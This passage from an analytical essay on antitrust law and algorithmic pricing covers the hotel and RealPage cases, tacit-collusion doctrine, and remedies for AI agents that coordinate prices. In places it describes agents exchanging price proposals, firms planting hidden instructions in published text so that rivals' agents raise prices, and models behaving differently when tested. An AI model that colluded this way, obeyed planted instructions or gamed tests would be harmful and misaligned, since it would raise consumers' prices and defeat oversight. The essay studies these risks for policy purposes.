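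These claims meet most of the requirements of *Interstate Circuit*, with the vendor in the role of the cinema manager. The Third Circuit inferred that each hotel understood that the others were committed to the same plan. It declined to require the guests to explain exactly how the algorithm passed information between hotels, because they could not know that without access to Cendyn's software.

The hotels signed up over a 14-year span, but the court held that signing up was not the relevant conduct. They had all used the software continuously from mid-2018, when the alleged conspiracy began. The judges added that a program that learns from new data could start to support collusion years after its first customer installs it. That seems right for this kind of software, but it makes the timing of adoption poor evidence for or against an agreement.

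The hotels also argued that they kept the final say over their prices. In response, the guests alleged that hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations, needed special permission to override one, were supposed to do so only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and received a score from Cendyn for how often they overrode them. The court relied on an old rule that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, whether or not they always stick to the agreement.

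### Rising prices and emptier rooms

The court put much weight on how the hotels' prices moved. Between 2017 and 2019, their combined occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. Casinos have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. A casino that was losing guests should have cut its price, unless it knew that the others would not respond by cutting theirs. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

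Collusion may explain the increase, but there are other possible explanations. US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of it. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, also opened its hotel in 2018. Adding rooms to the market can lower average occupancy and raise total revenue without any conspiracy, although it makes the higher prices at the older hotels harder to explain.

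Atlantic City's casinos may also have begun to treat rooms as a separate business. State reports that the court cites in a footnote show that rooms brought in about 11 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 and 19 percent in 2019, while gambling's share fell from 72 to 55 percent. The guests in Las Vegas had described hotels making a similar shift, from filling rooms to charging more for them. Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel pursuing profit instead of occupancy.

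In the test market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price reduces total sales by about 22 percent, so a cartel would produce fewer sales at higher prices. So would a cost increase, or several hotels separately discovering that they had been charging too little. At this stage the guests needed only a plausible inference, which the figures probably support when combined with the claim about private data, but the figures would be weak evidence at a trial.

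### Where the two cases differ

The rulings look contradictory, but the courts answered different questions about different allegations:

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with one vendor raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other through the vendor |
| Rivals' private data | No claim that one hotel's data shaped another's prices | The software pools the data to recommend prices |
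| Recommendations accepted | 90 percent, from the vendor's marketing | 90 percent, from the vendor |
| Overriding a price | Staff need permission | Staff need permission, only in extreme cases, and the vendor keeps score |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Lawyers who compared the cases mostly agree that the private data mattered most. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also contrasts the 90 percent figure with Las Vegas, where it says the hotels often ignored the recommendations. But the Las Vegas complaint contained the same figure, and Bea noted that the hotels' actual acceptance rate was not in the record. The figure comes from a company's advertising about how much customers trust its product. It doesn't show how often any particular hotel followed the recommendations, or whether it did so because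 it had agreed to or because they were good.

Both complaints concern GuestRev, but only the Atlantic City complaint alleges that the software uses rivals' private data. Neither court determined whether it does. The Atlantic City guests now have to find evidence for what they alleged. If discovery shows that the software never pooled the data, the main difference between the cases disappears, and so does much of the Atlantic City claim. No rehearing or Supreme Court petition appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

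The Third Circuit tried to limit its ruling. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, had asked whether petrol stations that use the same Excel formulas would be breaking the law. The judges accepted the concern but answered that a spreadsheet does not collect every station's private figures and send back prices. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, under which if a man named Bob may not gather confidential pricing plans from a whole market and then tell everyone what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

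The Bob test is useful when firms share a vendor, but less useful when each firm has its own adviser and the advisers see only public information.

Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among trial courts that a claim can survive if plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a vendor sensitive private data and that the vendor pooled it for its recommendations, and that without those allegations a claim of an agreement between competitors fails. Courts have let some cases proceed and dismissed others. Arnold & Porter lists a 2023 decision that let renters sue over RealPage's software and a 2024 decision that let a per se claim proceed against Yardi, another vendor of rental software. In March 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a case against Amadeus, which supplies software to the travel industry.

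### RealPage and the rents

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords, limited rent decreases and aligned rents among its users. Landlords also attended RealPage meetings where, according to the department, they shared sensitive information.

The two sides announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. Under the terms set out by the Justice Department, RealPage must:

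- stop its software from using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent;
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old, and never on active leases;
- measure geographic effects across a whole state or a larger area, not a city or neighbourhood;
- remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents;
- stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and keep pricing strategies and private data out of its meetings about the software;
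- accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against landlords that used the software.

A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the deal, according to an item from 19 May 2026 on Law360's case page for *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). In approving it, the judge did not decide whether RealPage broke the law. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the parties settled without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law, and that the judgment is not an admission.

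In September 2026 the department also filed papers for a settlement with Pinnacle, a rental property manager. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage argued its federal deal had left the states also suing it with nothing to claim, and that the states asked the court to reject that argument. In Tennessee, renters had sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. The court there approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Those settlements also ended the claims without a verdict, so the largest dispute over pricing software has produced very little case law.

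The federal settlement cuts the flow of current private data through the vendor and removes features that made it harder for landlords to lower rents. Tenants often negotiate or receive a free month, which can hide the real rent from other landlords. Where it does, the settlement should weaken monitoring and punishment. But a model can still learn from many landlords' private data once the data is a year old, so users of the same program may keep making the same errors.

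The settlement also allows RealPage's software, and any program a landlord buys elsewhere or builds itself, to use the rents that competitors advertise. The hotel and rent cases all involve a shared vendor and largely concern private data, and the poster sellers on Amazon had agreed in advance to use their software together. None of these cases involves competitors whose separate programs used only public prices and learned to coordinate by themselves. In such a case, there would be no vendor to act as the hub and no private data to pool, so a plaintiff would have to infer the agreement from the prices.

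## Can signals between autonomous systems amount to an agreement?

Lawyers have argued since the 1960s about whether prices alone can show an agreement. They had human managers in mind, whom a court could at least question about their intent. The same problem arises when programs learn to keep prices high by monitoring each other, but there may be nobody at either firm who intended to collude.

### Turner and Posner

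In 1962 Donald Turner, then the leading American authority on antitrust, asked whether a few sellers have agreed to anything when each sets its prices based partly on how the others will react. *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* (Panner, 2018) recounts that Turner thought the words of the Sherman Act might cover such pricing. But he saw no remedy for it, because each seller is acting rationally on its own. In a 1988 ruling that Harrington quotes, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. If firm B in the test market has just raised its price to 1.925, firm A must still set a price, and any sensible choice takes B's price into account.

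Richard Posner, then a law professor, disagreed with Turner in 1969. The economist George Stigler had shown that rational sellers in a concentrated market don't necessarily arrive at the monopoly price. That suggests that high prices require some deliberate coordination, which firms could choose to avoid. Posner also thought a remedy was easier to find than Turner believed.

Posner later became a judge and developed the comparison between a price rise and an offer in a case against the main American makers of a corn sweetener, *In re High Fructose Corn Syrup Antitrust Litigation* (Posner, 2002). He wrote that a firm that raises its price expecting competitors to follow can be seen as offering a contract, which they accept by raising theirs. People can make a contract without words, as when someone picks up a newspaper in a shop, meaning to pay for it.

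The comparison did not decide the case. Posner added that courts were generally thought to require an agreement that the parties had actually communicated, and the suing buyers accepted this. They won their appeal on other evidence, such as the makers having bought syrup from each other when they could have produced it more cheaply themselves. The comparison is also loose, because a newspaper has a printed price, while a rival can't tell from a price rise how long it will last or what the leader will do if nobody follows.

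### Twenty cents a text

Between 2005 and 2008, the four largest US mobile carriers each raised the price of a single text message from, usually, about 5 cents to 20 cents, although their costs were falling. Customers sued, and their main evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile manager called the latest increase "colusive".

The customers lost *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, in which Posner (2015) held that the manager evidently meant tacit collusion, which is lawful. A firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise" as long as it doesn't communicate with them about it. In 2002, Posner had compared the same conduct to an offer.

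In the opinion, Posner explains why he now thinks tacit collusion should probably stay legal. If it were illegal, a seller in a concentrated market could not tell which price was safe. It might have to prove that its price barely covered its costs, which would turn judges into price regulators. A new competitor that charged the going rate would count as colluding, so the rule could keep competitors out. Firms also follow a price leader for innocent reasons, such as believing that it understands demand better than they do.

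Panner, who represented Verizon in the case, argues that the carriers weren't colluding even tacitly. People who send a few texts a month don't change carrier over a few cents, so each increase would have been profitable even if the other carriers had not followed. In the test market, by contrast, a firm that raises its price alone to the monopoly level loses almost half its profit. Panner's distinction helps tell imitation from coordination, but it would not have changed the legal result, because Posner's rule also permits increases that are profitable only if rivals follow.

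### Kaplow's case against looking for communication

Posner was responding to Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor who had taken up Posner's own earlier position. In *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, Kaplow (2011) argues that the harm depends on how high prices rise and for how long, not on how the firms arranged it. The economic theory is the same whether or not the firms communicate, because courts won't enforce a cartel's contract. Firms that meet to fix prices must therefore rely on the threat of retaliation, just as firms that never speak do.

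Kaplow also points out that looking for evidence of communication can steer courts away from the markets where high prices are most likely to last. Suppose prices are suspiciously high in two markets. One has two petrol stations facing each other, which can keep prices high without communicating. The other has a dozen sellers that give secret discounts and could hardly coordinate without talking. A court will more readily infer secret talks in the second market, although the two stations are more likely to keep prices high for years. Kaplow calls this a "paradox of proof". Better pricing software makes it worse, because the more easily programs coordinate without communicating, the less a high price suggests that anyone talked.

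Kaplow rejects the objection that a ban would order firms to act irrationally, because a large enough fine changes what is rational. In the test market, each firm gains 0.114 per period from the monopoly price. If an authority caught one pair of colluding firms in four, fining each firm more than 0.46 for each period of high prices would make collusion unprofitable on average, without a court having to set prices.

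That addresses Turner's worry about remedies better than it addresses Posner's question about which price is safe, because a fine deters only firms that can tell what would trigger it. Kaplow accepts that mistaken findings could discourage ordinary competition and that there is too little evidence to identify the best rule with confidence.

### Whose act, and whose mind?

When software sends the signals, a court has to ask whether there was a meeting of minds, whose mind counts, and whether the system's act is attributable to the firm, as an employee's would be.

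A company can clearly be liable for its employees' antitrust violations. Harrington quotes *United States v. Basic Construction* (1983), an appeals ruling that a company can be criminally liable even if the employees disobeyed express instructions. EU law also attributes employees' conduct to the firm. In *VM Remonts* (2016), one outside adviser had worked on the bids of three competitors for a Latvian food contract. The EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's conduct only if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk.

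No court has decided whether a pricing system is more like an employee, a contractor or a tool. Mondaq's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age* notes that no case has yet tested decisions by AI agents. Lawyers advise their clients to expect little sympathy. Lexgo's *Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, says that companies generally cannot avoid responsibility by blaming their algorithms, and Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* gives a similar warning about criminal liability in the US. This advice leaves open whether a court would attribute a state of mind to the firm along with the act. For example, a firm is responsible for the prices its vending machine charges, even though the machine has no intentions.

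The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argued in 2026 that algorithmic collusion still requires human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. Sellers who send their figures to a vendor and get market averages back are exchanging information, which is often lawful. If each also commits to charging the vendor's recommended price, they are in a price-fixing conspiracy, even though they have promised each other nothing. Hovenkamp therefore thinks the Ninth Circuit wrongly decided the Las Vegas hotel case. In *Cartel Management Services*, Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel argue that existing US and EU law already covers vendors that run the coordination, for example by monitoring sellers or pressing them to comply.

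A reader of Hovenkamp's article asked about agents that are told only to maximise profit and then talk to each other. It is not obvious how Hovenkamp's test applies to this case, because the humans did not agree to anything.

The table gives the likely outcome in four situations. The firms share no vendor in any of them, and in the first three the systems only read public prices. Every entry is a prediction, because no court has decided such a case involving autonomous systems.

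| Situation | US law | EU law | Closest settled law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner tells the system to seek collusion | Probably no agreement | Probably no concerted practice | Managers may watch and follow rivals' prices |
| The owner finds out and leaves it running | Probably no agreement | Probably no concerted practice | The same |
| Neither owner knows | Probably no agreement | Probably no concerted practice | The same |
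| The systems exchange price proposals | Probably an agreement, if a court attributes the messages to the firms | Probably an infringement | Managers may not do this |

### The owner asks for collusion

Suppose the owner of a petrol chain instructs its AI system to get rivals to raise their prices and to punish any that don't. Clearly, the owner intends to collude, and the price rises are the firm's own acts because the system followed the owner's instructions. But one firm's wish to collude isn't a meeting of minds. Even if a rival's owner has separately given its system the same instructions, neither owner has committed to anything with the other.

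A US court could treat the instruction as evidence of motive, but motive proves little in a market with few sellers. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes the closest case so far, which concerns Amazon's Project Nessie. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that this program raised prices where it predicted other shops would follow. The court let the claim proceed under a statute other than the one against agreements, but treated Nessie as Amazon's unilateral conduct. Article 101 of the EU treaty also requires at least two firms, so an owner could try to form a cartel in either jurisdiction without breaking the rule against agreements.

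The instruction becomes much riskier legally for the owner once the firms have some contact. If the owner lets a rival know about the instruction, it starts to resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. If the system carries it out by messaging the rival's system, the owner can hardly claim that the messages were unauthorised.

Few owners would write such an instruction. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, expect them to use phrases like "maximize revenue" instead. They had two agents running on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. Agents told to be efficient had each taken over one product after two rounds, while agents told to dominate the competitor had only partly specialised after five. Two ten-round runs are very weak evidence, and specialising can be efficient. Still, a harmless-looking prompt doesn't rule out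 collusion, and it gives a court almost nothing to infer intent from.

### The owner finds out and does nothing

The owner may learn later that its system responds to every rival's price cut and that this has kept prices high. An owner who then leaves the system running knows what a human manager practising conscious parallelism knows, and US law allows that manager to carry on. *Brave New World of Robot Cartels* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017) doubted that monitoring the machines' price movements with profit in mind would be enough to establish an agreement without evidence that the people doing the monitoring had communicated.

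Knowledge mattered more in the Atlantic City case because the hotels allegedly knew they were all sharing private data with one vendor. This knowledge connected them to one another, which a company's knowledge of its own program does not do.

The travel agencies in *Eturas* that had to distance themselves from the discount cap had learned of it from a message sent to a group of competitors. An owner that discovers its system has been exchanging price proposals is in much the same position and would be wise to stop the exchange and report it. If the system has only read public prices, the owner has no such contact to distance itself from.

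Making liability depend on knowledge would also discourage owners from checking. A manager who sees only rising profits, as in Harrington's example of two booksellers, doesn't know whether the program punishes rivals or has misjudged demand. The owner could find out with a test such as forcing a price cut in a copy of the market, but running it would leave the owner worse off legally than not running it. The foreseeability test in *VM Remonts* would reduce this problem if courts applied it to software, because an owner could be liable for what it should have expected. Years of published experiments have made it harder for owners to claim that they couldn't have expected such behaviour.

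### Neither owner knows

In Harrington's example, two booksellers each buy a program that learns to set prices, unaware that the other has done the same. Prices eventually rise, and both managers are pleased and keep their programs. Harrington argues that the firms are colluding in the economic sense but have no agreement in the legal sense. Courts look for an overt act of communication, and these programs received only prices, sales and other ordinary market data. The managers can't have had a mutual understanding to limit competition, because neither expected the programs to limit it.

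Harrington uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room to ask whether the programs themselves could have reached an understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for arranging Chinese symbols. The answers convince the people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Harrington concludes that programs could coordinate prices without understanding that they are doing so. For a meeting of minds, each program would also have to understand that the other keeps its price high because of a shared expectation. Harrington doubts that a court would accept that programs understand this.

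Harrington wrote before firms could use language-model agents to set prices. These agents describe their rivals' expectations in plain words, but the descriptions are poor evidence of understanding, because some of Lee's agents wrote about cooperation while earning less than they would have under competition.

Harrington's conclusion doesn't really depend on Searle. Suppose a court treated each program exactly like an employee. Under the rule in *Basic Construction*, a firm is liable for an employee's violation. But two human pricing clerks who only watched and followed each other's prices would have done nothing unlawful, so there would be no violation to attribute to their firms.

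The US Justice Department took a similar view in 2017, saying in a statement Harrington quotes that firms which independently adopt the same or similar algorithms are unlikely to be liable without concerted action. For the EU, *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) finds a gap in Article 101 where self-learning systems coordinate without human input. Harrington also quotes lawyers who take the opposite view, that ignorance is no defence because programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that, under present law, compliance only requires that programs not communicate in ways forbidden to managers.

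Sethi thinks US law can reach even this case without a new statute. The Supreme Court has said that the Sherman Act covers tacit agreements, but has also held that mere interdependence is lawful. Page points out in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* that the meaning of "tacit agreement" is a major source of uncertainty. Sethi would put collusive pricing programs in that category. Sethi argues that courts tolerate tacit collusion between people because they can't prove it reliably and can't stop it without controlling prices. But experts can test a program, and a court can order a firm to replace it while still letting the firm set its own prices. Under this approach, choosing a collusive program when another would bring the same legitimate benefits would turn lawful interdependence into a tacit agreement, even if the firms had no shared intent.

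This answers Turner and Breyer better than courts could when managers set prices, because a firm can follow an order to use a different program. Sethi is less convincing in claiming that such a rule would create no error costs. Tran and Yu's audit, for instance, can count simple price copying as punishment. The concern about ordinary price-watching also remains, since a new shop whose program reads the going rate and charges it is doing what Posner wanted to protect. Sethi is also proposing how judges should read the statute, and *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court ruling that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful, still stands.

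### The systems write to each other

Suppose one system proposes a price of 1.90 from Monday, the other accepts, and both charge it. Two managers who did this would be fixing prices under US and EU law. Harrington, who considers silent coordination lawful, thinks programs would break the law if they coordinated through arbitrary messages unrelated to competition.

The systems here have done something that would be illegal for employees, so the case depends on whether the law attributes their conduct to their owners. Contract law suggests how a US court might reason. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If a program can commit its owner to buying paper, a judge may see little reason to treat a commitment to a price differently. The Chinese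 Room objection is also weaker here, because a contract depends mostly on what the parties said and did, not on what they privately understood. But this is only an analogy, and no court has applied it to a cartel between programs.

A criminal prosecution looks less likely to succeed than a civil claim for damages. DLA Piper (2026), commenting on a speech by a senior Justice Department official, notes that the department still has to show an agreement among competitors and general intent. If no person knew about the messages, it is unclear whose intent prosecutors could show.

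Liability is easier to predict in the EU, where direct contact that reveals a firm's future prices can be enough to establish it, even if the other firm promises nothing in return. Software might make it easier to test the presumption that a firm used what it learned from a competitor's message, because an auditor could run a saved copy of the firm's system without the message and see whether its price changes.

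US and EU law can treat an unanswered proposal differently. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, urged readers to join a cartel and ended, "I'm starting one. DM if you're serious." In the US, an invitation that nobody accepts isn't an agreement. In the EU, if a competitor's agent read a specific price proposal and stayed silent, a court could ask, as in *Eturas*, whether the firm had received it. The agent's log may show that it read the message, but a judge would still have to decide whether that means the firm knew.

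Firms could also hide messages in text meant for other readers. Lexgo's article describes competitors planting instructions in material they regularly publish, so that each other's agents raise prices on a set date. Firms that knowingly do this together are coordinating through a hidden channel, but a firm that does it alone is manipulating its rival's system without the rival having agreed to anything.

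Harrington's distinction between prices and messages is hardest to apply when a price also carries a message. The auction bids ending in 378 were real offers of money, but only a rival could use their last digits. The fares airlines filed weeks before anyone could buy them were similar. A sensible test would be whether the signal is of any use to customers. They can buy petrol at a posted price, but they have no use for a code in the last digits of a bid.

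If two learning programs invented such a code, their owners might not know it existed, and a plaintiff would first have to show that it meant something. One test would be to change only one program's last digits in a copy of the market and see whether the other program responds. A response could prove that the programs were communicating, but a court would still have to decide whether their owners had agreed to anything.

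## Which rules can reach coordination that is not an agreement?

If two firms' programs keep prices high just by reading each other's public prices, the firms have probably made no agreement under American or European law. A few competition powers don't require an agreement, but each requires an authority to prove something else. Lawyers developed these powers with human managers in mind.

### Inviting a rival to collude

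Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair methods of competition". Only the FTC can enforce it, and a case usually ends with an order to stop rather than a fine. The FTC has used it against firms that unsuccessfully invited a rival to fix prices. The Sherman Act's ban on agreements doesn't cover these failed invitations. An article titled *Section 5 of the FTC Act* counts five of these FTC cases between 1992 and 1998. In each, someone who seemed able to speak for one firm made the offer to an official of a rival. The rival apparently told the FTC, and the inviting firm settled.

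The FTC has to prove little in invitation-to-collude cases. In a later one against a company called DTC, it needed no evidence of market power, harm to competition or acceptance by the rival, according to Goodwin's *U.S. Antitrust Agencies Continue Enforcement Push Targeting Invitations to Collude* (2016). A note on JD Supra explains that the FTC finds it hard to tell whether a rival has accepted, and that even an unanswered offer can make coordination easier by revealing what the sender wants. The FTC also sees no legitimate business purpose in such offers, so it sees no harm in deterring them.

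The first two reasons fit a price signal between programs quite well, but the third doesn't, because customers also learn from a price rise what they will pay. Crowell & Moring's *Solicitations to Collude Are the Worst Type of Invitation* notes that the FTC has also pursued public invitations. Those invitations were spoken, however. Valassis, which sold newspaper advertising inserts, made its offer to its only significant competitor during a call with stock analysts. According to Jones Day (2015), the order against DTC bans talking to competitors about prices but lets the company publish information on its website and in advertisements. A program that signals through posted prices uses a channel that this order permits. It also has no reason to report a signal it receives, whereas the rivals in the five early cases apparently did.

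Courts have resisted a wider reading of Section 5. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's case against four makers of a petrol additive, some of which had announced price rises in advance and quoted uniform delivered prices. The court held that without an agreement, the FTC needs at least some evidence that a firm meant to restrict competition or had no legitimate reason of its own for its conduct. If an owner tells its system to get rivals to raise their prices, that instruction is evidence of intent, so Section 5 probably reaches a firm that tries to form a cartel alone. It is much less likely to reach two owners who never knew what their programs were doing, since wanting a profitable pricing program is a legitimate reason to run one.

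The FTC has already used section 5 against pricing software, in its claim over Amazon's Project Nessie. A win would show that a firm can break the law by exploiting its rivals' predictable responses, without inviting anyone to do anything. The FTC's 2022 policy statement takes a broad view of its powers. The statement was still in effect in April 2026, according to *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), a critical paper by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

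### Fixing the market instead of punishing the firms

Britain's market investigation power best fits coordination between two independent systems. The CMA can investigate whether any feature of a market, including the firms' own conduct, prevents, restricts or distorts competition, and it can order changes if one does. The CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination this way without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding, so the power could apply even if neither owner knew about the coordination.

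In 2014 the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, concluded that Britain's large cement producers were coordinating, and it could impose remedies without finding a cartel agreement. It made one producer sell a plant so that a new competitor could enter, restricted the publication of fresh market data, and banned letters that announced the same price rise to every customer. A similar order for pricing software might limit how often a program can change its price or how quickly it can read a rival's. But when Perth's regulators limited how often petrol retailers could change their prices, the retailers reached a stable pricing pattern sooner than those in Melbourne.

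The CMA does not appear to have used a market investigation on pricing software yet. Such an investigation also cannot impose fines, takes well over a year and covers only one market. The CMA would still need to find out why prices are high, because an order that makes it harder to punish price cuts would not help if the cause is a mistake that two programs share.

### Dominance held jointly

Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. In guidelines adopted on 3 September 2026, the European Commission (2026) says that tacit coordination can be enough for this "collective dominance", even without an agreement or structural link between the firms. An authority has to consider whether the firms can easily arrive at shared terms, whether each can see that the others keep to them, whether a credible deterrent stops them from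 cheating, and whether outside competitors or customers could disrupt the arrangement.

The Commission expects software to help with the first two. Its guidelines say that algorithms from platforms or other third parties may let firms coordinate even when their costs or sizes differ, and that artificial intelligence may make an opaque market easier to monitor. A footnote adds that the growing use of algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance". The chapter on tacit coordination grew between the draft and the final version, as White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* points out. But the Commission concedes that such enforcement has been rare, and it has not yet brought a case of this kind over pricing algorithms.

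On the third point, the guidelines require an authority to prove only that a credible deterrent exists, not that anyone threatened or punished a rival. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough. Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market would produce this kind of evidence. Tran and Yu trained two pairs of agents to charge 2.00. The pair that matched price cuts would probably meet the requirement, while the pair that ignored them probably wouldn't.

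Dominance itself is lawful, so the authority must also prove an abuse. The guidelines cover only abuses that shut out competitors. Colluding programs might commit one by selling below cost whenever a newcomer appears. If the programs only overcharge customers, the authority would have to show that the price is excessive. The guidelines say their principles on dominance apply in those cases too, but they don't say when a price is excessive. EU case law looks for a significant and persistent gap between the price and a fair benchmark. In the two-firm test market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price, which a court might not call excessive. Posner's worry about judges becoming price regulators fully applies here.

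One advantage of using Article 102 against autonomous systems is that the authority generally needn't show that anyone intended the abuse, because abuse is an objective concept. Some forms of predatory pricing are an exception.

The Commission can also settle a case without finding that firms agreed. In July 2016 it obtained commitments from 14 container shipping lines to change how they publicly announced price increases, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *'Invitations To Collude' Targeted By US And EU Enforcement*. Such commitments could stop firms from signalling through advance announcements, but they are of little use when the signal is the price customers pay.

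### What the new American statutes cover

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends.

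The definition of a common pricing algorithm isn't limited to private data, so two shops that feed public prices into the same language model might both be using one. But that is lawful unless they also conspire or somebody coerces them. Two separately built programs that share no vendor and no data seem to fall outside the definition.

Another clause, on pleading, may matter more to such cases. Plaintiffs bringing any claim under the Cartwright Act now have to make an agreement plausible in their complaint, but they needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Customers of two silently coordinating firms would still have to prove an agreement at trial and would probably lose. But more of them might reach discovery, where they could demand the programs and logs that an audit needs.

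New York's law on rent-setting software took effect on 15 December 2025. It forbids landlords to set rents, knowingly or recklessly, on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does so if it collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends terms. The law doesn't require the data to be private, so read literally, it might cover a landlord whose own program gathers competitors' advertised rents, even if those competitors run unconnected programs. But a court could decide that software serving a single landlord doesn't perform a coordinating function. If courts adopt the literal reading, the law would cover landlords who use independent systems, but only in rental housing.

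Connecticut's statute, in force since 1 January 2026, also concerns rents but targets software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, so it does not cover two programs that read only public listings.

Federal guidance may follow the same pattern. The two US antitrust agencies are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the update should address, and one wanted clarity on third-party algorithms, especially those that use private data from several rivals. Lawmakers and lawyers have concentrated on shared vendors, which are also the focus of the court cases.

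### Outlawing the program

Harrington proposes making certain pricing programs illegal even without an agreement. A court can test a program, unlike a manager's private plans. To decide what to ban, researchers would let learning programs compete in simulated markets, then look for properties that the learned rules have in runs that ended in collusion but not in runs that ended in competition, such as punishing a price cut. A firm that used a program with a forbidden property would be liable.

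A ban on collusive pricing programs can directly reach two systems that act independently. But competitive programs also lower their prices when a rival does, and a newcomer that copies the going rate matches a rival's cut in full. A broad ban would therefore make firms give up useful software, or even ordinary price matching. Harrington's approach partly addresses this problem, because the simulations can show how often a proposed ban catches competitive programs and how much efficiency is lost. These results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated market resembles the real one. The method also suits a program with a fixed rule better than a language-model agent that rewrites its notes every period.

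Certification would move the test to before the agent's first market decision. A developer or owner would have to show that the agent does not sustain high prices against a range of competitors. This makes sense for agents that arrive already trained, but the firm might end up running something different from what was certified. Fish and colleagues and Lee found that a few lines of the prompt or a different mix of rivals can change prices a lot. An authority could instead certify the whole set-up, including the prompt and the data feed, and repeat the test after every material change. That would be expensive, and it assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in the market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI* that models can act differently if they infer that they are being tested.

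Mandatory audits would check programs already in use. The CMA currently only advises firms to audit their data and algorithms where needed, and for language models it suggests testing how the wording of the prompt changes the outcome. Under a legal duty, an owner could no longer protect itself by not checking what its program does. The main objection is that audits would lead authorities to condemn innocent sellers. For instance, a slow seller that merely anticipates a faster one fails Hartline's test. Authorities could avoid much of this by treating a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof, and by limiting the duty to large sellers in concentrated markets.

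### Making price cuts pay

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines rules that an online marketplace could set, since it decides which sellers its customers see. If it shows only the cheapest seller, two patient sellers can still charge the same high price and share the display, each fearing a price war if it undercuts the other. The paper's theory and simulations with Q-learning programs suggest that a rule works better if it also rewards a seller for having cut its price in the past.

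To see why, take a simplified case where the marketplace shows customers only one of the two sellers in the test market. The most profitable price is then about 1.80, and if the sellers take turns being shown, each earns an average profit of 0.276 per period. Under the obvious rule, a seller that undercuts by a cent earns the whole 0.552 for one period and then faces retaliation, so sellers with a discount factor above 0.5 can still collude.

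Now suppose a seller that wins the display by cutting its price keeps it until the other seller is at least 0.40 cheaper. After cheating, that seller can set its price at 1.40, and its rival would have to sell at cost to take the display back. The cheating seller then earns 0.367 per period, which is more than its share of the cartel's profit, so cheating is profitable no matter how patient both sellers are.

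The rule works by treating sellers unequally, so customers may never see a product they would have preferred. Johnson and colleagues find that customers can still gain overall because prices fall. They also find that the marketplace can profit, which gives it a reason to adopt such a rule even though no law requires it to. The rule cannot affect petrol stations or other sellers that customers find for themselves.

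### An enforcer inside the market

Two recent studies tested remedies on language-model agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used markets in which two firms choose how much of two products to make. They formed six pairings from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each pairing ran 15 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion and market division to the prompt.

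In the third regime, a separate program monitored the public market data for signs of coordination, such as each firm taking over one product. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and could finally suspend it. A firm could regain good standing by returning to more balanced production. The agents received notice of their status every round.

The researchers graded each run from 0, no evidence of collusion, to 4, severe:

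| Regime | Average grade | Runs graded severe |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 6% |

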